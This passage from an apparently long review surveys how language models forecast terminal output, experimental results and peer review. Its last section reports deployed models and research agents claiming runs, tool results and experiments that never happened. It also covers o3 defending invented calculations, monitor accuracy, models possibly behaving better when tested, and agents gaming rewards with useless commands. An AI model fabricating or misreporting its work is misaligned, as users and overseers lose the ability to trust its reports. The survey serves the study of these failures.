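The success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 about doubled for two of the three models, though the counts are small. Out of 445 attempts per model, successes rose from 12 to 23 for Qwen3-8B, from 23 to 48 for Qwen3-14B, and from 34 to 35 for the model trained on demonstrations. The gains on the similar tasks are proportionally smaller but more consistent.

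The demonstrations were about 15,000 records of a stronger model at work. On tasks like those in training, Qwen3-8B did as well with ECHO as with demonstrations followed by reward training (63.7% compared with 63.5%), but on TerminalBench-2.0 ECHO closed only half the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the terminal's output how terminals behave, while expert demonstrations also teach it which commands to try and when to stop.

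To check that the models had learned to predict the terminal, the researchers measured their log loss on the terminal's replies to commands from another model, Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-14B, the loss per token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on less familiar ones. Reward training alone made the agents more successful but hardly changed the loss, so an agent can get better at using a terminal without getting better at predicting it. Still, training it to predict the replies also helped.

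The loss fell much more on tasks like those in training, which suggests that the model partly learned standard phrases and file names, so the lower loss doesn't show that it simulates a computer. FAIR and the Qwen team also found much of this text easy to predict. It is also unclear whether Code World Model, which FAIR trained on such replies in a separate stage, simulates a computer. Both models learn from records in which the command comes immediately before the reply, which makes the reply easier to predict than a finished program, where the model must allow for replies it never sees.

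Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8-billion-parameter agent for another 100 steps without rewards, teaching it only to predict the terminal's replies to its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those in its earlier training and by 10 points on a new set of Python tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. They reported the best result from any point in the extra training, which favours the method, and for the unfamiliar tasks they first removed runs containing badly formed commands. They think Python tasks suit this training because a script's error message usually points to what the agent should change.

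The weight λ also had to stay small. At 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs ended up issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent can lower its loss this way because it chooses its own commands, whereas a model that predicts other people's finished text can't change what comes next.

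## Forecasting laboratory results and referees' decisions

Experimental results and referees' decisions are harder to predict than terminal output, because the text given to a model rarely determines them. Researchers have tested how well language models predict these outcomes, often comparing the models with human specialists.

### 405 questions from new papers

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote 405 questions from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have read the answers. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements but not the findings, and the models couldn't search the web. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice. Another 32% ask for an answer in words, which a different language model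 marks against a specialist's criteria. The remaining 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range a specialist chose.

One question is about two species of monkey, white-faced and brown capuchins. To measure tolerance, researchers scattered pieces of apple in a small area and recorded how many monkeys of the same species fed there together. They also gave the monkeys three puzzle boxes with food inside. The model has to choose whether white-faced capuchins are similar to brown capuchins, higher on both tolerance and problem-solving, lower on both, or more tolerant but worse at the puzzles. The right answer is that they are lower on both. Someone who knew that brown capuchins use tools and tolerate each other at close quarters would probably guess this. A model predicting the finished paper wouldn't need that knowledge, because the paper's title gives the result.

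Other questions give forecasters less information. In one, they must predict how many decibels the output of an optical device would drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 is correct. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the drift is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, their best guess will be within 0.8 decibels of the truth only 21% of the time, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

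The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. A group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, got about 20% right on questions matched to their specialities. The experts did best in physics (26%) and worst in chemistry (9%). The multiple-choice questions have three or four options. If only one option is right each time, someone who guessed at random on these and got all the remaining questions wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. The weakest models did little better.

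In April 2026, Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 25.3% and Llama 3.1 8B last with 14.7%. It listed the same 15 models, none released after December 2025, so it didn't include the stronger models from 2026.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that specialists had collected for each question, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Nearly all the models did better with the full list than with only the facts they didn't already know, so part of their error came from failing to use their own knowledge. Better inference could remove that part. But most models did worse when they wrote their own background notes before answering.

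### Recognising a predictable result

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

The experts' ratings are very useful to anyone deciding which forecasts to trust. As a rough calculation, suppose the experts had used only the highest and lowest ratings. To average 20% accuracy, they would have given the highest rating to a fifth of the questions. Someone who knew only that average would have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer was right, and seeing the rating would reduce this by 0.35 bits. The models' ratings would reduce it by almost nothing.

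Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions whose answers experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own ratings of predictability didn't identify those questions.

### Choosing the true abstract

Models did much better on an earlier test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built BrainBench from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each, a specialist wrote a false version by changing the result but not the background or methods, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases" throughout. Models and neuroscientists had to choose the true version.

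The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Every model did better than the human average. Counting only answers from the fifth of people who claimed the most expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version of an abstract and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model which was true. A model is therefore right whenever it has a lower loss per token on the true abstract, which makes BrainBench close to the ordinary task of predicting finished text. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty. A forecaster who is right 81.4% of the time removes 0.31 bits of it, and one who is right 63.4% of the time removes 0.05.

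### Why the two tests disagree

| | BrainBench | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the true abstract from two | Choose an option, describe the result or give a number |
| Score from random guessing | 50% | About 10–13% |
| Models | 81.4% on average | 14–26% |
| Experts | 63.4% | About 20% |
| Measure of a model's confidence | Difference in perplexity | The model's own rating from 1 to 5 |
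| Papers published | 2023 | After March 2025 |

Question format accounts for much of the difference in raw scores. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and asked the models to answer in words, nearly every model became less accurate. But the experts in each study answered in the same format as the models, so format alone doesn't explain why the models had a large lead over the experts in one study and almost none in the other.

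The surrounding text is a more likely reason. Researchers usually write an abstract after they know the results, so its opening sentences can give away the finding, and a model trained on many abstracts can learn which openings go with which findings. The specialists who wrote the SciPredict questions described each experiment afresh, and reviewers removed questions whose set-up stated the answer.

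The false abstracts may also contain clues. If someone reverses a finding but misses a later phrase that depends on it, the text becomes slightly inconsistent, which raises its perplexity. Luo and colleagues checked the abstracts for this, but when they had GPT-4 write 100 extra items, their instructions listed such contradictions among its common mistakes. Clues that the experts missed would have to reveal the answers to about half of the items to explain the whole gap between 63.4% and 81.4%. That seems like a lot, though fewer could explain part of the gap.

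Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, and concluded that the models combine information from the whole abstract, including the methods. The drop shows that the models weren't just detecting awkward wording in the altered sentences. It doesn't show whether they relied on knowledge of neuroscience or on hints in the abstract's framing, because removing the context removes both the methods and the hints.

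Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as those with 70 billion or more, which is surprising if the task depends on long chains of inference. The difficulty of items for one model had a correlation of 0.75 with their difficulty for another model, but 0.15 with their difficulty for neuroscientists. This suggests that the models relied on statistical regularities that the neuroscientists didn't use. Training one small model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised its score from 83% to 86%.

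The two studies also reached opposite conclusions about calibration, partly because they measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues used the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts and found that every model, including those tuned for conversation, was right more often when the gap was wide. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, which fits the earlier finding that base models are better calibrated than the chatbots made from them. Both studies tested only whether accuracy rises with confidence, not calibration in the strict sense.

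Differences in training cutoffs probably matter less. Some BrainBench abstracts may have appeared online before a model's cutoff. But Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised them, and scores were no higher for papers from early 2023 than for those from late 2023. A small model that they trained only on neuroscience papers, without the test items, also beat the experts.

### Experiments on people

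One might expect language models to do best at predicting experiments that measure what people say, because their training data is largely things people have said. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. For example, some participants might read a message about climate policy while others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the experimental materials, along with profiles of invented participants, had it answer as each participant, and calculated the effects from its answers.

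The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this held for unpublished studies too, so GPT-4 wasn't just recalling results. Here the method does simulate what the researchers consulted, since the model stands in for the people they surveyed.

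The simulation predicted the size of the effects less well. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz on the version that *Nature* published in July 2026, GPT-4 got the direction right but overestimated the effects about twofold, as did human forecasters. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which test people in ordinary life rather than by questionnaire. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* describes similar work on economic field experiments, in which models made useful predictions but had blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms.

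Predicting the answers themselves is harder than predicting differences between groups. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared real surveys from early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6's answers to nearly 300 survey questions as simulated Americans. The estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average. Donald Trump's approval rating was 46% among the simulated Americans, compared with 34% in the real survey. Only 3% of the simulated Americans had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of real adults.

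An error of that kind can cancel out in an experiment. If simulated people's approval of a policy is 12 points too high whether or not they have read a message about it, the difference between the groups will still be right. The level of public opinion in a particular month depends on recent events, so a model needs information about those events to predict it.

### Forecasting machine-learning experiments

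The code and data almost entirely determine the result of a machine-learning experiment, but working out the result from them usually takes as much computation as running the experiment. Researchers therefore rely on intuition to decide what to run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested language models on this intuition, using pairs of methods from conference papers. Given descriptions of two methods and the paper's tests, a model had to say which method won on more of the tests. Each of the 1,585 pairs in the test set included at least one idea newer than the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model in the study.

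GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did only slightly better, even with a tool for finding earlier papers. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs raised its score to 77%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted the model as right only if it chose the better method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that picked the same method both times for arbitrary reasons would score 50%. The models without this training may therefore have had some real ability that their scores don't reflect.

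Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from language research. The system was right on 29 pairs, and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22, which is no better than chance. With so few pairs, the difference could partly be luck. On unpublished projects by researchers in the same field, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

The model may have learned from its training which kinds of idea tend to win in published papers. Authors who propose a method generally publish when it beats the alternatives, so a model could do well by spotting the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues tested one version of this and found that the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. The system scored lower on unpublished projects, as one would expect if this selection helped it, but its score on published language research was nearly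 the same as on the unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models trained on past outcomes did as well as or better than frontier models.

Newer models do better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the size of an effect instead of choosing between two ideas. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The same models then made the changes and measured the new scores. Five models predicted each new score from the old program, its score and the change. Bansal and colleagues excluded failed runs and unusable answers, which left 269 changes to analyse.

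In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the predictions and the real changes have in common. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, for each unit of real change. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is how much the real change rises for each unit of predicted change.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
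| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The slopes don't support Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that all the models underestimate large changes, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce the same pattern. Someone who rightly gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days "underestimates" the rain on the seven days when it falls. To judge whether predicted changes are too small, we have to start from the forecast and look at what happened afterwards. By that measure the models' predictions were too large, because the real changes averaged only 62% to 80% of what they predicted. GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects in the social-science experiments.

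Some of the ideas intended to worsen the score may have been easy to recognise, which would raise the figures for direction. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for plausible proposals instead of sabotage, and many ideas had the opposite effect on the score from the one intended.

Predictability varied widely with the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds from photographs. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the error, because when two different models each implemented the same 66 ideas in a separate check, 58 of the pairs of scores were close together. A better forecaster could therefore have removed some of the error. Longer reasoning raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference to the two weaker models.

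*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests language models' forecasts against more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. Giving a model what researchers had learned from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its forecasts and the results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. Across 13 models, this information could improve forecasts more than switching to another model or increasing reasoning effort alone.

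### A simulated year of research

A text predictor trained on papers has to predict what researchers will study as well as what they will find. *PreScience* (2026), from the American non-profit research institute Ai2, tests this with about 100,000 AI papers from October 2023 to October 2025. Models must predict who will work together, which earlier papers a team will build on, what its new paper will say, and how many citations it will receive in a year.

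To test the third of these abilities, a model was given the team and the earlier papers the team built on, and had to write the title and abstract. Another model scored its attempt against the real abstract from 1 to 10. GPT-5 did best, averaging about 5.6, while a paraphrase of the real abstract scored much higher. For predicting future collaborations, counting how often two researchers had published together worked better than more complex methods, and no method could reliably predict first-time collaborations. The papers that later received many citations were the hardest to forecast.

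Ai2 also ran the steps in sequence to simulate a year of AI research, adding each month's invented papers to the literature before generating the next month's. Each invented paper differed from earlier work about as much as a real one does, but the invented papers grew more alike over the year. The simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than the real ones, so the loss of variety came from the language model that wrote the abstracts.

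A calibrated predictor that sampled in proportion to its probabilities would generate papers as varied as the real ones, including unlikely ones. The language model may instead have tended to generate the most typical paper for each team, which helps it score well on a single abstract but reproduces a whole literature poorly.

### Two committees, one paper

A referee's decision depends on the referee as well as the paper. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and they repeated the experiment in 2021. Both times the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. Wen and colleagues cite 75.8% agreement for 2021 and compare it with the agreement among their own experts.

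The committees agree on 75.8% of papers partly because they reject most of them. If each accepts a quarter of papers, someone who always predicts rejection is right 75% of the time. At that acceptance rate, disagreement on 24.2% of papers means that each committee accepts 12.1% of all papers alone and both accept another 12.9%. A paper that one committee accepts therefore has only about a 52% chance of being accepted by the other.

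The disagreement also limits how well anyone can predict a decision from the paper alone. Suppose each paper has its own chance θ of acceptance, and the two committees decide independently given that chance. They then disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the observed disagreement rate implies that θ(1 − θ) averages 0.121 over all the papers. A forecaster who knew θ exactly would predict the more likely decision and be wrong with probability θ or 1 − θ, whichever is smaller. That probability is always between θ(1 − θ) and 2θ(1 − θ), so the best possible accuracy is between 75.8% and 87.9%.

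The limit on log loss is tighter. The entropy of a yes-or-no decision is at least 4θ(1 − θ) bits, so even the ideal forecaster loses an average of at least 0.48 bits per decision. A forecaster who knew only that committees accept a quarter of papers would lose 0.81 bits. Greater skill can therefore reduce the loss by at most a third of a bit per decision.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models come close to this kind of skill. The models are given research proposals based on papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and have to separate those whose papers received high marks for soundness from those whose papers received low ones. It uses two prompts, a standard one and one it calls aggressive. The table gives the share of each kind of proposal that three open-weight models classified correctly.

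| Model | Standard prompt: unsound | Standard prompt: sound | Aggressive prompt: unsound | Aggressive prompt: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 17.3% | 84.0% | 52.4% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.6% | 80.7% | 89.9% | 20.2% |

With the standard prompt, Llama accepted nearly every proposal, sound or not. The aggressive prompt made all three models reject more proposals of both kinds. The average of the share of sound proposals accepted and the share of unsound proposals rejected was between 50% and 58% for each model and prompt, where random guessing would give 50%. The prompt mainly changed how often the models accepted proposals, and hardly changed how well they distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones.

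The test is harder than predicting a decision from a finished paper, because a proposal contains no results. Reviewers' marks are also noisy, so a perfect score isn't possible. But ICLR submissions and their reviews are public, and *SoundnessBench* acknowledges that models may have read some of them in training, which would raise the models' scores. Larger or newer models may do better than these three.

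### Beating experts with base rates

The tests use different measures, but most can be converted into bits. The table shows roughly how many bits each forecaster would save compared with someone who knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. For correlations, the saving is I(r) = −½ log₂(1 − r²), assuming that forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed and that any consistent exaggeration in the forecasts has been corrected.

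| Test | Forecaster | Bits saved per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True abstract from two | 15 models, average | 0.31 |
| True abstract from two | Neuroscientists | 0.05 |
| Effects in survey experiments | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Better of two published methods | GPT-4.1 trained on outcomes | 0.22 |
| Size of a change in score | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 |
| Size of a change in score | Kimi K3 | 0.10 |

No forecaster reduced the loss by a full bit, while the loss on an exact figure, such as the 34% slowdown in cell growth, is about six bits.

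None of these results requires superhuman inference, even where the models beat the experts. A neuroscientist has read a few thousand papers at most, while a model has effectively read most of the field, so it has better estimates of how often each kind of experiment gives each kind of result. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on many noisy signals from across the field. If so, step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 scored 77% after training on outcomes alone but only 48% after training on its own written reasoning, though that reasoning was probably poor.

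But base rates don't explain everything. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra forecast the effects of changes to programs better when they reasoned for longer, which wouldn't happen if they were relying only on how often such changes help. The three strongest models also did worse when they saw a description of the change without the code, though the combined benefit of the code and a sample of the data was clearly larger than chance only for Opus. Inference seems to help most where the text contains much of what determines the outcome, as a program does.

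The experts in these tests were also forecasting other people's experiments, usually in a few minutes. A stricter test of superhuman inference would compare a model's predictions with those the experiment's designers made before seeing the result. Registered Reports come close to providing this because they state hypotheses in advance. But Scheel and colleagues found support for the first hypothesis in only 44% of them, so a model that always predicted "not supported" would be right 56% of the time, more often than the researchers, without any knowledge of psychology.

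## Deployed models that report work they did not do

People who test forecasting ask a model to guess, but users of a deployed model usually want it to do the work. A model can write as though it ran the code or looked up the figure when it didn't.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its launch. The model could not run code in these tests, but it often told users that it had run code. In one conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

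o3 also defended such claims. A user asked it for a large random prime, and it gave a number and described software checks it claimed to have run. When the user showed that the number wasn't prime, o3 said it had made a copying mistake and couldn't recover the real prime because it had closed the session.

Transluce found the first cases by hand. It then had another language model hold many conversations with o3, steering them towards requests of this kind, and searched the transcripts for false claims. The behaviour was easy to reproduce, but the test didn't measure how often ordinary users encountered it. In the same kind of test, OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without a separate reasoning stage.

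OpenAI later confirmed the pattern in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with that model. OpenAI wrote that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences.

### OpenAI's own rates

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To measure this, it gave tasks that couldn't be completed to o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. The table gives the share of deceptive responses.

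| Task | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle the agent can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing the web with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a chart, with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

Before these tests, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks of the same three kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines questions that have no answer, the share of those questions it declined rose only from 44% to 53%. So part of the large improvement in the table may be specific to the obstacles used in GPT-5's training.

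Most real tasks aren't impossible, so OpenAI also ran a monitor over conversations representative of everyday use. The monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. OpenAI estimated that 81% of flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases. If those figures held in everyday use, about 2.0% of GPT-5's responses would be deceptive.

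The monitor's accuracy figures may not hold in everyday use, because OpenAI measured them on an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations, and the share of correct flags depends on the mix. If half of that collection was deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. The rate can't be that high in everyday use, where the monitor flagged only 2.1% of everything. The collection must have contained mostly honest conversations, or honest ones that were unusually hard to judge. The monitor may also miss cases in which the model's reasoning treats a false claim as true, as one would expect when a model has simply copied how people report their work.

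OpenAI repeated these measurements for GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026. It added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A developer can use such a series to see whether its models are improving, but it can't compare its rates with another company's because it chooses the categories, conversations and grader itself.

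Models may also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in deployment. Within individual test environments, though, Apollo found no consistent link between this awareness and deception.

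### Tools that return nothing useful

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, independent researchers Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower case with tighter controls. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or claimed that a made-up rule prevented it from giving one.

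Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model tested, gave dishonest responses to 14.1% of the 688 requests that fell within the tools' stated purpose. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| "ok", with the response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
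| "ok", without the field that held the answer | 14.0% |
| "ok", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "ok", with garbled characters for the value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The highest rates probably overstate the harm, because Sethi and colleagues counted a response as a fabrication even if it only passed the unusable content on as the answer. A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to be misled, so inventing a balance of $4,182.30 is far worse.

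In other cases no tool ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 records of 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of records. The main cause was the software around the model, which accepted the final answer and never sent the tool request if the model wrote both in one go. A text predictor will readily write both, since it can continue a transcript past the point where the tool's reply should appear.

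The usual scoring, a crude text comparison, marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct, while Gurram's program, which checked the calls and the values, accepted 5.6% of the same answers. Human annotators had also approved eight answers that described a plausible result although the agent had run nothing, because they had only a description of the task to compare the answers with.

### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

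A research agent's task involves much more work than a single tool call, and its readers are less likely to check each step. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Chen, Xiong and colleagues reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases, often after a program had failed to run. The coding stage used only ten tasks, and the 80% includes results that were unsound but not invented.

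Such inventions tend to appear where readers look least. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that extends existing machine-learning papers. Some of its papers described extra experiments it never ran, although its instructions explicitly forbade this. These appeared mostly in the supporting analysis rather than the main results.

The largest test so far is *Into the Unknown*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). Scientists connected with American national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers, mostly their own. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. The instructions required, among other rules of conduct, that every number in a paper trace to a log. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6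 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

A paper had to meet all of about 18 integrity criteria, so an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently, would still fail about 60% of the time. But the six weakest agents met only 54% to 67% of the criteria on average, so the strict standard doesn't explain their results.

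GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the best performer. To check for bias, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also rated OpenAI's agents cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. However, it passed 12 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the grader.

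Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that the paper didn't match the code in 52% of checks, that numbers couldn't be traced to their source in 38%, and that results were written directly into the code in only 1%. One paper reported 400 passes over the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when there had been nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 without proper support. For 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but the paper misreported what it was, for example by taking it from a different experiment or presenting a standard deviation as an average. The other six appeared nowhere in the files. They conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom invent them.

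Their own control weakens this conclusion. They shifted the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were wrong by design, and 88% of those also matched something in the files. So even if agents had invented all 53 numbers, chance could have produced about as many matches as the 47 they found. The shifted numbers were close to real ones, though, which may make them likelier to match than invented numbers. Some mismatches do look like mix-ups. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the files recorded for the baseline. Others look like coincidence. One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, and the matching line in the files recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds.

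Agents can also mislead readers with results they did obtain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the InnovationEval project, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when evaluators removed the selection.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examines two agent-written papers. Reviewers checked every model call and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents withdrew their initial, more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents misreport their work, but they show that long, unsupervised research doesn't always end in false reports.

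### Copying, reward, forgetting and error

A model could learn to make many of these claims by copying authors who really ran their code, through the policy averaging that Weihs and colleagues analysed. OpenAI traces some deception to deceptive text in the training data, but honest text is enough. The MacBook claim fits this account, since programmers often name their machine when they report a calculation. The answers about missing charts fit too, because people who answer questions about a chart have nearly always seen it.

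If copying is the cause, a base model should make such claims at least as often as the assistant trained from it. Models should also report a failure when the preceding text shows one, because human authors do. Gemini's 0% after error messages fits the second prediction.

Training rewards may also explain these false claims. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model checked it, so claiming to have checked may earn a higher score. OpenAI writes that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning. If so, false claims should become more common with more of this training, which would fit Transluce's finding that OpenAI's reasoning models made more of them. But Transluce compared finished products, which also differ in other ways. A stricter test would give the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant at several stages of its training.

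OpenAI disabled the tools in its training tasks or had them return error codes. If its browsing test worked the same way, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases where the failure was visible, while Gemini gave none. This difference hints at an effect of reward, since copying would not predict it. The tasks weren't equivalent, though, because a model may remember the answer to a question about the public web and present it as a search result, but it can't remember the balance of a fictional account.

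One possible cause, Transluce suggested, is that OpenAI's reasoning models don't keep their private reasoning from one turn to the next. When a user asks how o3 found a number, o3 has no record of what it did and has to make up an account. This could explain the story about the closed session, but not the claims o3 made in its first answers. Long research runs give a rough test of the more general idea that agents lose track of their work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the relationship disappeared when they compared runs by the same agent and controlled for the task. The scores depended far more on which agent did the work than on how long it worked.

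Some false statements are ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent confuses two columns of a results file. OpenAI noted in its system card for o3 that the model makes more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. Ordinary mistakes should understate the work about as often as they overstate it. Both examples, 400 for 320 and ten for nine, overstate it, and it would be easy to count all such errors by direction from the public records. An ordinary mistake can't explain o3's claim about the MacBook, because there was no true claim for o3 to get wrong.

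These causes can act together. A model might first learn from people's writing to say it ran the code, then say so more often because graders rewarded the claim.

### What lowered the rate

GPT-5's results on impossible tasks show that training helped. They don't explain why o3 behaved as it did, since rewarding honest admissions would suppress the habit whether o3 had copied it or been rewarded for it. Anthropic compared ways to make models more honest and found that prompts encouraging honesty and further training on general examples against deception worked best.

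Whether an instruction works seems to depend on its form. The Jr. AI Scientist papers contained invented experiments despite a ban on them, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* broke rules they had been given in advance. For Gemini, a firmer instruction to rely on the tool's output only reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 12.1%. But when Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, the rate fell to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. The status line makes a hidden failure visible, and the model already handled visible failures well. The surrounding software can also check the line automatically.

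Other remedies rely on the software around the model. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software for agents that work on genome writing. It copies each tool result into the answer, so the model never writes the figure itself and cannot make it up. Without this software, the same models readily made up figures, but all 70 test questions asked for quantities that only a tool could supply, so the rates would be lower in normal use. For the agents that Gurram studied, a simpler fix would be to have the software stop the model as soon as it has written a request.

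Checking afterwards works less well. Gurram tried a program that withheld suspicious answers, but it did no better than withholding answers at random. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had more success with a program that looks for each reported number in the agent's files and compares the words around it with the label in the file. Of the 85 numbers it confirmed, 78 had the right source. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted more of the genuine numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. The program confirmed only about a quarter of all results, and in a separate sample, an estimated 57% of the numbers it left unconfirmed were properly supported.
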